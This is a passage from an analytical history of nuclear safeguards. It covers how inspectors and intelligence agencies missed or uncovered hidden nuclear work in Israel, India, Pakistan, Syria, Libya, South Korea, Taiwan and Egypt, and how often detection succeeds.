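Eshkol tried to delay the 1965 visit until after elections that November. American agencies called his explanation flimsy. They calculated that if nobody inspected the reactor between January 1964 and January 1966, it could make 6 to 12 kg of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020). Eshkol dropped the delay but did not give way on the length of the visit.

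### The plant under the canteen

The French-designed complex had included a plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel, deep underground, from the beginning, but the American calculations assumed that Israel had no such plant. The French company Saint-Gobain supplied the plant under a separate contract and finished it in about 1965, and Israel began producing plutonium in 1966. Just before the war of June 1967, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices with cores made at the plant. The American team had ruled out the plant's existence about a month earlier.

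The public learned about the plant in October 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, gave his story and photographs to the London Sunday Times. Francis Perrin, a former French high commissioner for atomic energy, then confirmed that the complex was designed for weapons.

Edwin Kintner, an AEC engineer who had been on at least two of the teams in the late 1960s, said it was "a hard thing to accept" that his team had been so badly duped about the separation plant (Cohen and Miller, 1994, *Phone Interview with Edwin Kintner by Avner Cohen and Marvin Miller*). He remembered a thorough search. When a warehouse was locked, the director sent for the key. One evening Kintner and a colleague climbed 50 or 60 feet down to a tank of radioactive liquid with flashlights and a Geiger counter, and found too little radioactivity for it to be reprocessing waste. He also counted the fuel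 in the storage pond and judged from its blue glow that it had contained enough plutonium for one or two weapons.

Miller read Kintner an account by the journalist Seymour Hersh. Hersh wrote that the plant occupied six levels, down to 80 feet underground, beneath a windowless two-storey building with a canteen and showers, and that staff bricked over the lifts before foreigners visited. Hersh also wrote that one team leader, Floyd Culler, noticed fresh plaster and paint, but Kintner did not remember any. Miller added that the Israelis had built a false control room whose instruments showed less power than the reactor was producing.

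Kintner was recalling events from 25 years earlier and got some of them wrong. He thought his first trip was the first technical visit. He also remembered a film of spent fuel on its way to a ship bound for France, and said the CIA had confirmed the shipment. Cohen and Burr write that Israel never returned spent fuel to France and reprocessed it every six months. There is little reason to doubt that the visitors looked hard, but they had one day at a site where the staff had spent weeks preparing for them.

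American analysts had also made the visitors' task harder by assuming that a separation plant would require a new political decision, which they expected to notice. A joint intelligence committee had reported in December 1960 that the project included such a plant. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) points out that every known later estimate until the late 1960s treated the question as unsettled. In February 1967 several Israelis told the American embassy that the plant was finished or nearly so, and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence office urged that the next team investigate, but it is unclear whether the team ever heard about this.

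The National Security Archive concludes that the visits did little to deter Israel. Eshkol told colleagues he was afraid the Americans would discover the plant and expose him as a liar, but he kept building it. The visits may even have made matters worse, because the State Department used them to reassure other countries. After the 40-minute tour of 1962, American diplomats told President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt that it had confirmed Israel's statements about the reactor.

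### What Washington believed by 1969

American officials were slow to conclude that Israel was building nuclear weapons. A State Department paper of December 1967 still held that Israel had not started a dedicated weapons programme, although Israel had assembled its first devices about seven months earlier.

Carl Duckett, a former senior CIA official, testified in 1978 that the agency had drafted an estimate ten years earlier concluding that Israel had nuclear weapons. It drew on the opinion of the physicist Edward Teller, who had contacts among Israeli scientists and called his view conjecture. According to Duckett, President Lyndon Johnson ordered the CIA's director not to tell even the secretaries of state and defence. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on this testimony says that nobody has found such an estimate.

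Surviving papers give a firmer date of 1969. A background paper for President Richard Nixon that September, written with the CIA's agreement, said Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb", according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). By August 1974, American intelligence believed Israel had stockpiled a small number of weapons, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1974).

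The United States did not press Israel harder as it learned more. In 1969 senior Pentagon officials wanted to use a delivery of Phantom fighter jets as leverage. In a memorandum published by Burr and Cohen (2014), the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, wrote that doing nothing "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". President Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage. He met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September, and no record of their conversation has surfaced. Later documents suggest that she promised not to test or announce a weapon, and that he stopped pressing her.

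The last American visit to Dimona was in July 1969. AEC participants complained afterwards that their government would not support a real inspection, in which they could ask direct questions. American officials had once hoped that the IAEA would take over the inspections, but it never has (Cohen and Burr, 2015, *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*).

Kennedy had threatened Israel with a heavy loss (C in the deterrence formula), but the visits gave him only a small chance of detection (p). By the time American officials were fairly sure that Israel had the bomb, Nixon had reduced the threatened loss to almost nothing.

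### Norway's heavy water

Dimona's reactor ran on natural uranium, so it needed heavy water. In 1959 the Norwegian company Noratom sold Israel 20 tonnes that it had bought back from Britain. British officials had seen no need for a peaceful-use condition. One of them wrote that it would be "somewhat overzealous" to insist on safeguards, according to a file reported by The Washington Times (2005).

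Norway attached conditions to its sale of heavy water to Israel. *Conversation of June 5, 1959* (Fullerton, 1959), an American official's note of a meeting in Oslo, describes a secret agreement between the two governments that gave Norway inspection rights. *Heavy Water Cheaters*, by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against nuclear exports, reports that Israel bought another 3.9 tonnes from the United States by 1963 and made similar promises. Norway therefore supplied about five-sixths of the total. The promises covered any plutonium made with the heavy water, so enforcing them would have ruled out an Israeli bomb from Dimona.

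Norway last inspected the heavy water in 1961, according to the Wisconsin Project's *A Heavy Water Whitewash*. The reactor started two years later, so no Norwegian inspector ever checked the water while it was in use. Norway took up the matter again only after Vanunu's disclosures and asked for an IAEA inspection in 1987. Israel refused, arguing that nobody could tell Norwegian heavy water from other stocks and that the IAEA was biased against Israel, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*.

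Israel's first argument is weak, because so much of its heavy water came from Norway that the reactor could hardly have run for long without it. But Norway did not pursue the question for 26 years. The Jerusalem Post's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway* recounts that in 1991 Norway bought back 10.5 tonnes and gave up its right to inspect. The official explanation for the missing half was that Israel had used it up over the years.

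### India's "peaceful" explosion

Canada openly supplied India with a reactor called CIRUS, which started up near Mumbai in 1960. The United States provided the heavy water. Each supplier also provided half of the first load of fuel, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006). India promised to use all of it for peaceful purposes, but IAEA inspectors did not check the reactor. The agency did not exist when Canada agreed to the sale, and its Board approved a general safeguards system only in January 1961.

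Canada tried to get better terms before the reactor started, but its position was weak because it feared that the reactor would fail on Indian-made fuel and embarrass Canada. It felt it had to reach agreement with India to get Canadian fuel into the core and keep Canadian advisers at the site, according to an American official's note published by the National Security Archive. The official, who had spent years arguing for safeguards, deplored the result.

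The promise also depended on the meaning of "peaceful". In the 1960s the American and Soviet governments were both studying the use of nuclear explosions to dig canals and reach oil and gas, and the NPT provides for members to share in any benefits. But the treaty's ban on nuclear explosives covers devices for these purposes too, because they could also be used as weapons. India had not signed, and it insisted that peaceful uses included explosions. American officials called its plans "tantamount" to developing a weapons capability, according to the National Security Archive.

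The United States warned India in 1970 that it did not accept India's interpretation, according to a cable in the State Department's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974). The cable also records that Canada's nuclear regulator thought in 1972 that a country could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion but has since admitted that it was testing a weapon design. It is less clear whether India broke its contracts, because it had told both suppliers for years how it interpreted them. The suppliers could have demanded a definition of peaceful use, or inspectors, before they delivered anything.

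A month later the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, told Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, that American safeguards had also proved "lousy", according to the Wilson Center (1974). Sharp asked how to stop other buyers from doing the same, and Kissinger apparently had no answer. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India and ended it in May 1976, after talks on stronger safeguards failed. But India already had the CIRUS reactor and ran it until 2010. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that much of India's weapons plutonium came from it.

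### Karachi and Kahuta

Pakistan made the material for its weapons somewhere other than the plant inspectors were watching. That plant was a power reactor near Karachi, which Canada had built and which began running under IAEA safeguards in the early 1970s. Most power reactors have to shut down to refuel, which gives inspectors a fixed occasion to count the fuel. Operators at Karachi could change small bundles of fuel while the reactor was running, so inspectors depended on cameras and on knowing how much fuel Canada had delivered.

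After India's test, Canada demanded stricter safeguards from Pakistan too. Pakistan refused, and Canada cut off fuel and spare parts at the end of 1976. The embargo made the existing safeguards harder to carry out. By 1980 Pakistan was making its own fuel, so inspectors no longer had a foreign supplier's figures to compare with its records. They asked for more monitoring equipment, and in 1981 the IAEA said it could no longer give full assurance that no fuel had been diverted. Pakistan later accepted better equipment, and nobody has shown that any fuel went missing.

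Pakistan made the uranium for its first bombs at Kahuta, near Islamabad, in an enrichment plant that inspectors had no right to enter. A. Q. Khan had worked in the Netherlands from 1972 for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He copied centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers, and returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. Pakistani agents then bought parts from European firms. They smuggled some and bought others legally, because export controls did not yet cover many of the components. Khan later used the same contacts for his sales abroad, including to Iran's centrifuge programme.

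Western governments knew about this early. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in the 1970s not to arrest Khan, so that the agency could monitor his activities. The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of the enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Americans needed Pakistan as a route for arming the Afghan resistance. By 1981 they were offering Pakistan a $3.2 billion aid package.

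A 1985 law made further American aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that the country did not possess a nuclear device. Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush made that certification until 1990, when Bush declined. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before. Pakistan had probably been close to a working bomb for several years, so the timing suggests that American policy depended more on the war than on Pakistan's enrichment work at Kahuta. Pakistan tested its weapons in May 1998, a few weeks after India's second round of tests.

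### Tighter export rules and an exception

India's 1974 nuclear test led the United States and other exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear sales. Its first published guidelines, in 1978, required safeguards on the goods that members sold and barred buyers from using those goods in any nuclear explosive. These rules would have covered CIRUS but still allowed a buyer to run other plants without inspection.

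In 1992 the group's members agreed to sell the main nuclear technologies only to countries with safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear facilities, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The weapon states recognised by the NPT were exempt. Israel, India and Pakistan could all make bombs by then, so the rule came too late to prevent their programmes, though it could still penalise them for staying outside the treaty.

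Exporters did not always follow the rules or want to follow them. A German firm diverted Norwegian heavy water to India in 1983, according to Aftenposten's *Norway's Heavy Water Scandals* (1988). Russia was later able to build two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India because it had signed the contract before the 1992 rule took effect.

In July 2005 the United States offered India a way back into nuclear trade if it separated its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. India wanted to be treated like a recognised weapon state, with the option of taking plants out of inspection later. *Issues in Science and Technology* argued that the suppliers should drop the deal if India would not accept permanent safeguards.

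The Nuclear Suppliers Group approved an exemption for India in September 2008. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under safeguards by 2014. It kept the other eight outside, along with its military plants and its fast breeder reactors, which can produce large amounts of plutonium. The safeguards on the 14 were meant to last, but India reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stopped.

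Supporters could say that inspectors would see much more of India's programme than before. Critics replied that imported uranium for the inspected reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs. The critics have the better argument about weapons, because India decides which plants are civilian, and inspecting those plants cannot limit what it makes in the others.

### Do the holdouts weaken the treaty?

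These countries' refusal to join can also count as evidence that the treaty constrains its members. In February 1970 Israel told the United States that it had no intention of signing. Membership would have brought IAEA inspectors to Dimona regularly, with access to operating records and spent fuel, and Eshkol had already been nervous about one American visit a year. Without such inspections, Israel could have signed and continued its weapons program. India would have faced the same problem with inspections at CIRUS.

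Iraq could cheat as a member of the treaty because it could put its secret work in buildings it never declared. Israel and India relied on large reactors that other governments already knew about, so they had more to fear from inspectors than Iraq did.

The holdouts have still harmed the system. Khan's designs helped two treaty members, Iran and Libya, to start secret centrifuge programmes. American tolerance of the holdouts also undermined the claim that the rules applied to everyone. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) reports that two officials lobbied Kissinger on the issue early in the Nixon administration. He told them that any country with major security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. A treaty member with dangerous neighbours could easily apply that reasoning to itself.

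The 2008 exemption went beyond tolerating India's weapons, because it gave India the nuclear trade that other countries had earned by giving up the bomb and accepting full inspection. Even so, no member has left the treaty to seek the same terms. India waited 34 years after its first test for those terms and got them largely because the United States wanted it as a partner. A smaller country could expect a similarly long exclusion from nuclear trade, but could not expect an exemption at the end of it.

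## Syria, Libya and smaller cases of undeclared work

Syria, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and Egypt had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, but each did not declare some of it. Foreign intelligence found the hidden work in Syria, Libya and Taiwan, and inspectors later confirmed it. Inspectors found more of the hidden work themselves in South Korea and Egypt, where it was on a much smaller scale.

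| Government | What it hid | For how long | What revealed it | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | A reactor, its fuel plant and about 73 tonnes of uranium metal | The reactor from 2001 to 2007, the uranium until 2026 | Israeli and American intelligence | Evidence that the building was a reactor, and eventually a count of its fuel |
| Libya | Centrifuge purchases, uranium imports, plutonium experiments and bomb drawings | Early 1980s to 2003 | Intelligence on the Khan network, then Libya's confession | An inventory, seals and checks of Libya's account |
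| South Korea | Laser enrichment and an older plutonium experiment | 4 and 22 years | Its own disclosure under the Additional Protocol, after earlier questions from inspectors | The amounts and the history of the experiments |
| Taiwan | Preparations to separate plutonium | About a year, after an earlier attempt in the 1970s | A senior scientist working for the CIA | Traces of other plutonium work, years later |
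| Egypt | Uranium stocks and small reactor experiments | More than a decade | Papers by its own scientists | A list of the missing material and experiments |

### The building at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large box-shaped building at Dair Alzour, also called Al Kibar, in eastern Syria. Syria's comprehensive safeguards agreement required it to declare a reactor as soon as it decided to build one, but it had declared only one, a very small research reactor near Damascus.

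According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), satellite images show that construction began between April and August 2001. The building was therefore visible from space for about six years. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that American agencies began collecting information on nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea in 2001, but did not conclude that the building was a reactor until the spring of 2007.

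Nobody told the IAEA until April 2008, seven months after the raid. President George W. Bush later wrote that he had wanted to expose the reactor and have Syria dismantle it under IAEA supervision, but Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, rejected the idea. Olmert had a serious argument, because Syria could have stalled until the reactor was running, and bombing it then would have spread radioactive material. But after the raid, inspectors could no longer see the intact building, where a single visit might have settled the question.

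### From possible to "very likely"

Inspectors visited Dair Alzour on 23 June 2008, and Syria let them into every building still there. Syria had removed the remains of the destroyed building long before the visit, having begun to clear and level the ground within seven weeks of the raid.

Syria said the building had been military and could not have been nuclear, partly because the area lacked reliable electricity and treated water. The inspectors found that the pumps could cool a 25-megawatt reactor, the size other governments had alleged, and that there was enough electricity to run them. Older images showed a structure inside the building with roughly the dimensions of a reactor's radiation shield.

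Swipe samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that Israel's missiles had brought them, and pointed out that one sample had three particles while four others taken within 30 metres had none. Israel replied only that it "could not have been the source". Syria's explanation was weak, because weapon makers use depleted uranium and these particles were natural uranium. But a few particles could not prove that the building was a reactor, and in November 2008 the IAEA still could not exclude a non-nuclear purpose. It complained that the use of force and the late information had "severely hampered" its work.

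The agency had also asked in May 2008 to visit three other places that governments had linked to the site. Soon afterward, satellite images showed landscaping there and the removal of large containers. Syria refused the visits and did not let inspectors return to Dair Alzour.

Inspectors made one discovery without a tip in 2008, when samples from the declared research reactor near Damascus were found to contain processed uranium that Syria had not reported. Syria eventually attributed it to small experiments with uranium it had produced itself. The discovery did not lead inspectors to Dair Alzour's fuel.

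By 2011 the agency had concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board's resolution that June, IAEA (2011), adopted this conclusion and noted that Syria had refused to discuss the site seriously since the 2008 visit. Seventeen members voted for it, six voted against and eleven abstained. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

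Inspectors arrived at the firmer wording by studying procurement records, images and samples, without visiting the site again. They had made a good case about a building that no longer existed, but they still did not know where its fuel was.

### Seventy-three tonnes of uranium

The government of Bashar al-Assad relented slightly in 2024 and let inspectors sample the three related locations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that the samples contained uranium particles produced by human activity. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities told the agency that they had no information to explain the particles. Kroepke's *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (2025) reports that they agreed in June 2025 to unrestricted access to four locations.

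The largest discovery was at a different site, a store outside Damascus known as "Site 99". Israel had been watching the store and had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States discussed the site for more than a year, and that Israel threatened to bomb it again if the nuclear material stayed there. When American officials raised it with the new Syrian government, the Syrians said they had not known about the material. Syria declared the site to the IAEA on 17 July 2026, and Grossi visited it a month later.

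An American official had told Axios that the store held yellowcake, or uranium ore concentrate. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe* reports that inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in finished fuel rods. The intelligence had identified the right place but was apparently wrong about most of what was stored there. The difference matters because yellowcake can be used in many kinds of nuclear programme, while clad rods of natural uranium metal are fuel for a particular type of reactor. North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes of such fuel, so Syria had enough for roughly one full load of a similar reactor.

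In August 2026 inspectors at Dair Alzour saw excavated cooling equipment that was consistent with a reactor, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). They also visited a store with large quantities of graphite, which such a reactor needs to slow its neutrons. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) summarized the agency's findings as a gas-cooled graphite reactor similar to the one at Yongbyon, along with a plant that had made the reactor's fuel and a place where Syria stored that fuel.

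Grossi said the reactor had been almost complete and would have been very efficient at making bomb material, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). In 2008, American officials were confident about the reactor but much less confident about a weapons programme, partly because they had not found a plant to separate plutonium. The Associated Press reports that the IAEA now links one of the related locations to "planned reprocessing activities". This link, the secrecy and the type of reactor make a peaceful purpose hard to believe, though inspectors have not described a finished reprocessing plant or any work on a bomb.

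On 9 September 2026 the Board voted unanimously to end the investigation. The Institute for Science and International Security objected that the report left out the full scope of the reprocessing project and of North Korea's help. Grossi said he had no current mandate to look further into North Korea's role (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). Syria had no Additional Protocol in force, and the European Union urged it to adopt one without delay.

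The 2026 findings confirmed the agency's 2011 judgement, but inspectors could make them only after a revolution. As in 2007, foreign governments knew about an important site well before they brought in the IAEA.

### Libya's mail-order programme

Libya joined the NPT in 1975, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1980. Inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tajoura, near Tripoli, where the Soviet Union had built a 10-megawatt research reactor. They saw mostly the declared reactor and its fuel. Libya had put undeclared uranium targets into that reactor and later admitted separating plutonium "in very small quantities" from at least two of them, according to an account reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The amounts were far too small for a bomb, but inspectors had missed the misuse of a reactor they were visiting.

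Libya bought most of its programme. Between 1978 and 1980 it imported 1,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, which contained roughly a hundred significant quantities of natural uranium, and did not declare it. In 1997 it began buying centrifuges from A. Q. Khan's network. In September 2000 it received two of a more advanced type, which it called the L-2, and then ordered 10,000. If they had all worked, they could have enriched enough uranium for perhaps ten bombs a year. The network also sold Libya uranium gas and drawings of a nuclear weapon.

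American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials there removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors.

Libya began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004), before the seizure that American officials often presented as the turning point. It had reportedly been signalling since the 1990s that it wanted normal relations with the West, according to *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Sanctions and the invasion of Iraq that same March both gave Libya reason to make a deal.

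The October seizure probably had a narrower effect, which was that Libya could no longer assume the other side did not know about the programme. Libya was still receiving large shipments of centrifuge parts while it negotiated, and may have hoped to keep the programme in reserve.

### How close Libya was

By the end of December 2003, IAEA head ElBaradei had led inspectors through four Libyan sites. They found a lot of equipment, but very little of it worked. Most of the parts for the newer L-2 centrifuges were casings, and Libya did not have the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside the casings that are among the hardest parts to make. It had assembled nine older centrifuges but said it had never put uranium into them. The uranium gas it had bought contained less uranium-235 than the IAEA's threshold for one bomb.

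The weapon drawings were a serious discovery, but they were incomplete, and Libya had no team capable of turning them into a device. ElBaradei judged that the programme was at an early stage and years from a weapon, while American officials stressed that it was more advanced than they had expected. Both can be true, because Libya had bought more than foreign agencies knew but had learned to use very little of it. Building a bomb would have taken several more years at best, and Libya would have needed the network to keep delivering parts and advice.

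American aircraft flew out the drawings, the uranium gas and the most sensitive centrifuge parts in January 2004, and a ship took most of the remaining equipment in March. IAEA inspectors recorded and sealed the important items before they left, so the agency could confirm what had been removed. Russia took back about 16 kg of highly enriched reactor fuel, which Libya had declared. Libya then reported another container of centrifuge parts, which searchers at Taranto had missed aboard the BBC China.

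Inspectors spent the next four years checking Libya's account against samples, shipping papers and information from other countries. They also used Libya's equipment to trace the suppliers that had served Iran. The agency moved Libya to routine inspections in 2008.

Libya's failures to report lasted from the early 1980s to the end of 2003, according to IAEA findings quoted in Islamweb's *Libya Refined a Small Amount of Plutonium in Nuclear Program*. The IAEA's Board found Libya in non-compliance on 10 March 2004, but reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya's cooperation (IAEA 2004). Lenient treatment gives other violators a reason to confess. That reason weakened in 2011, when rebels backed by NATO air power overthrew and killed Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi. North Korea has since cited Libya's fate as an argument for keeping its bombs.

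### South Korea, Taiwan and Egypt

South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. That August the government disclosed that scientists at a state laboratory had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, to an average of about 10% and a peak of 77%. The material contained less than a millionth of a significant quantity of uranium-235. Inspectors then established the history of this and other experiments, including the separation of less than a gram of plutonium in 1982. They had found plutonium traces in samples from Seoul in the 1990s, and South Korea had refused earlier requests to visit the laser laboratory. The protocol worked as its drafters intended, but South Korea was willing to comply with it. The Board expressed serious concern and made no finding of non-compliance.

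Taiwan had a Canadian-supplied research reactor similar to India's CIRUS, and IAEA inspectors visited it. The United States forced Taiwan to stop its plutonium work in the 1970s, but in about 1987 Taiwan secretly began building new cells for separating plutonium. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of its nuclear research institute, was working for the CIA and fled to the United States in January 1988. Taiwan depended on the United States for defence and reactor fuel, so Washington was able to make it shut the reactor and end the programme within months. Inspectors contributed little to the discovery. In 2004 diplomats said environmental samples taken much later showed that plutonium experiments had continued into the mid-1980s.

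In 2004, IAEA analysts noticed publications by current and former Egyptian nuclear officials that described work Egypt had never reported. Inspectors found that Egypt had failed to declare about 67 kg of imported uranium compounds, some uranium metal and a series of small experiments in its research reactors between 1990 and 2003. It had also not reported an unfinished pilot plant designed to separate plutonium. A government trying to hide a bomb programme would probably not have let its scientists publish the results, so poor reporting is the likelier explanation. Inspectors found no sign that Egypt had separated plutonium or enriched uranium, but in 2007 and 2008 they found particles of highly enriched uranium at the research centre that houses the reactors. Egypt thought the particles had arrived on contaminated transport containers. It has refused to adopt an Additional Protocol as long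 as Israel remains outside the NPT.

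## What counts and statistics across states show

Counting cases gives a better idea of how often inspections succeed or fail than case histories do, although there are few cases to count. The first ten efforts in the table took place in states that had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. "Exposed" gives the year outsiders first identified the work, followed by the delay.

| Hidden work | Agreement at the time | Began | Exposed | First source | Outcome |
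|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: enrichment and bomb design | Comprehensive | 1981 | 1991 (10 years) | National intelligence, during post-war searches | Inspectors dismantled it |
| Iran: centrifuge programme | Comprehensive | 1985 | 2002 (17 years) | Exiled opposition group | Iran declared it and went on enriching |
| Iran: Varamin and related weapon sites | Comprehensive | 1999 | 2018 (19 years) | National intelligence, from a stolen archive | Organised work ended in 2003; non-compliance finding in 2025 |
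| Iran: Fordow plant | Comprehensive | 2002 | 2009 (7 years) | National intelligence | Iran declared it; the United States bombed it in 2025 |
| North Korea: plutonium | Comprehensive from 1992 | 1989 | 1992 (3 years) | Inspectors | Withdrawal from the NPT, bomb test in 2006 |
| Libya: centrifuges and uranium | Comprehensive | Early 1980s | 2003 (about 20 years) | National intelligence | Libya gave it up |
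| Syria: reactor | Comprehensive | 2001 | 2007 (6 years) | National intelligence | Israel destroyed it |
| Taiwan: plutonium separation | Similar in scope to comprehensive | 1987 | 1988 (1 year) | National intelligence, from a scientist working for the CIA | Taiwan stopped under American pressure |
| South Korea: plutonium and laser experiments | Comprehensive | 1982 | 2004 (22 years) | Own disclosure | No finding of non-compliance |
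| Egypt: reactor experiments | Comprehensive | 1990 | 2004 (14 years) | Inspectors, from published papers | No sign of a bomb programme |
| Israel: Dimona | None covering the site | Late 1950s | 1960 (about 2 years) | National intelligence | First devices in 1967 |
| Pakistan: Kahuta | None covering the site | 1976 | By 1979 (about 3 years) | National intelligence | Weapons, tested in 1998 |
| South Africa: bomb programme | None covering the bomb material | 1974 | 1977 (3 years) | National intelligence | Six bombs, later dismantled |

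A few cases are missing. India's reactor was never secret. American officials confronted North Korea over its enrichment work in 2002, but there is no firm public date for its start. Baker also counts Yugoslavia but does not date its programme. Argentina and Brazil had weapons programmes while outside the treaty.

### How coding choices change the numbers

The median delay for the first ten efforts is 12 years. Inspectors were the first to discover two of the ten. Both figures depend on debatable choices.

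| Way of counting | Median delay | First found by inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| First ten efforts, as listed | 12 years | 2 of 10 |
| Later starting dates for Fordow (2007), Libya (1997) and South Korea (2000) | 6 years | 2 of 10 |
| Without the small experiments in South Korea and Egypt | 8.5 years | 1 of 8 |
| Inspectors also credited with Iraq, Iran's centrifuges and South Korea | 12 years | 5 of 10 |
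| With Israel, Pakistan and South Africa added | 7 years | 2 of 13 |

The delay depends most on which starting dates are used. The median halves with the later dates, which are those of Libya's first centrifuge purchases, South Korea's laser work, and the date Iran gave for Fordow.

Even on the most generous count, inspectors come first in only half the cases, and three of those are arguable. Inspectors get credit for Iraq because their photographs of Al Tarmiya helped to identify the enrichment equipment, although that discovery was possible only because Iraq had lost a war. They get credit for Iran's centrifuges because they uncovered the Tehran workshop after the exiles had pointed to Natanz, and for South Korea because they had asked about plutonium traces years before the government confessed.

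Every version probably understates the delays. A programme enters the table only after someone exposes it, so one that began in 2001 can show a delay of at most 25 years, and one that is still secret does not appear. For the same reason, the fairly short delays for Syria and Fordow are poor evidence that detection has improved.

A longer delay does not always mean more danger. Libya spent about 20 years buying equipment and could use little of it, while Syria nearly finished a reactor in six years.

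None of the first ten efforts is known to have produced a bomb before it was exposed. Foreign governments noticed the other three within about three years, but all three countries built bombs anyway. Early discovery achieved little in those cases because the governments that knew had other priorities or applied too little pressure.

### Where the first tip came from

National intelligence was the first source for six of the first ten efforts and all of the last three. Patrick Roberts's *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows?* reports a similar result from an earlier set of cases, in which the agency itself had detected violations only in North Korea. Roberts thinks the agency has sometimes been slow to adopt better tools because it also has to promote nuclear power and improve safety, and it is unclear which task comes first.

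The American news site Defense One (2015) takes a kinder view, accepting that the IAEA has missed violations but arguing that its record compares well with that of intelligence agencies whose budgets are hundreds of times larger. That claim is hard to defend if the test is who found a site first, but more persuasive on value for money and accuracy. Intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's programme before 1991, and American officials were wrong in 2002 about its aluminium tubes, which inspectors judged correctly.

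The table can't include errors of that second kind because it lists only programmes that existed. A full comparison would also count false alarms, such as the reports of an underground Iraqi reactor, because otherwise an agency that suspected every state would appear to have an excellent record.

The intelligence in the first ten cases also came from very few governments, mainly the United States, Israel and Britain. They mostly watched their adversaries, with Taiwan the clear exception. They may look less closely at a friendly country, or keep what they find to themselves, as American officials did for years with Israel. An inspectorate that depends on such tips will therefore cover some countries much better than others, even if its rules are the same for all.

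### Seven attempts inside the treaty

Baker's 2023 tally, based on a Belfer Center dataset, lists seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were NPT members barred from having them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. None acquired a bomb while still a member. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* also reports that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

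This depends on North Korea having left the treaty in 2003, three years before its first test. The other members have never settled whether that withdrawal was valid. If it was invalid, one of the seven is a failure. The legal answer makes little difference to how well inspections worked, since North Korea built its nuclear plants and made its first plutonium while it was a member.

The record on detection is much weaker. Inspectors missed secret facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built under comprehensive agreements without the Additional Protocol. They also missed South Korea's purchases abroad and research in Yugoslavia. Among the successes, Baker lists the detection of North Korea's false plutonium declaration and the 2011 judgement on Syria's reactor, which came four years after Israel had destroyed it.

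The hidden uranium that inspectors counted in Syria in 2026 adds to the weaker system's failures. It does not affect Baker's claim about the stronger system, because Syria had no Additional Protocol in force.

### The stronger system's few tests

Baker claims that comprehensive agreements with the Additional Protocol have had no known major failure. He acknowledges that this proves little, because he knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for making bomb material while under the protocol, and of only one, Iran, that pursued weapons at all while under it.

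Such a short record is weak evidence that a system catches most attempts. If a system misses a fraction m of all attempts, the chance that it catches n attempts in a row is (1 − m) to the power n. A system that misses 63% of attempts would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty, since 0.37 cubed is about 0.05. A system that misses 95% of attempts would have about the same chance of catching one out of one, as would a system that misses 26% of catching ten out of ten.

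Even this is too generous, because it assumes the number of attempts is known. People usually learn of an attempt when someone detects it, so a perfect detection rate for known attempts is partly guaranteed by definition.

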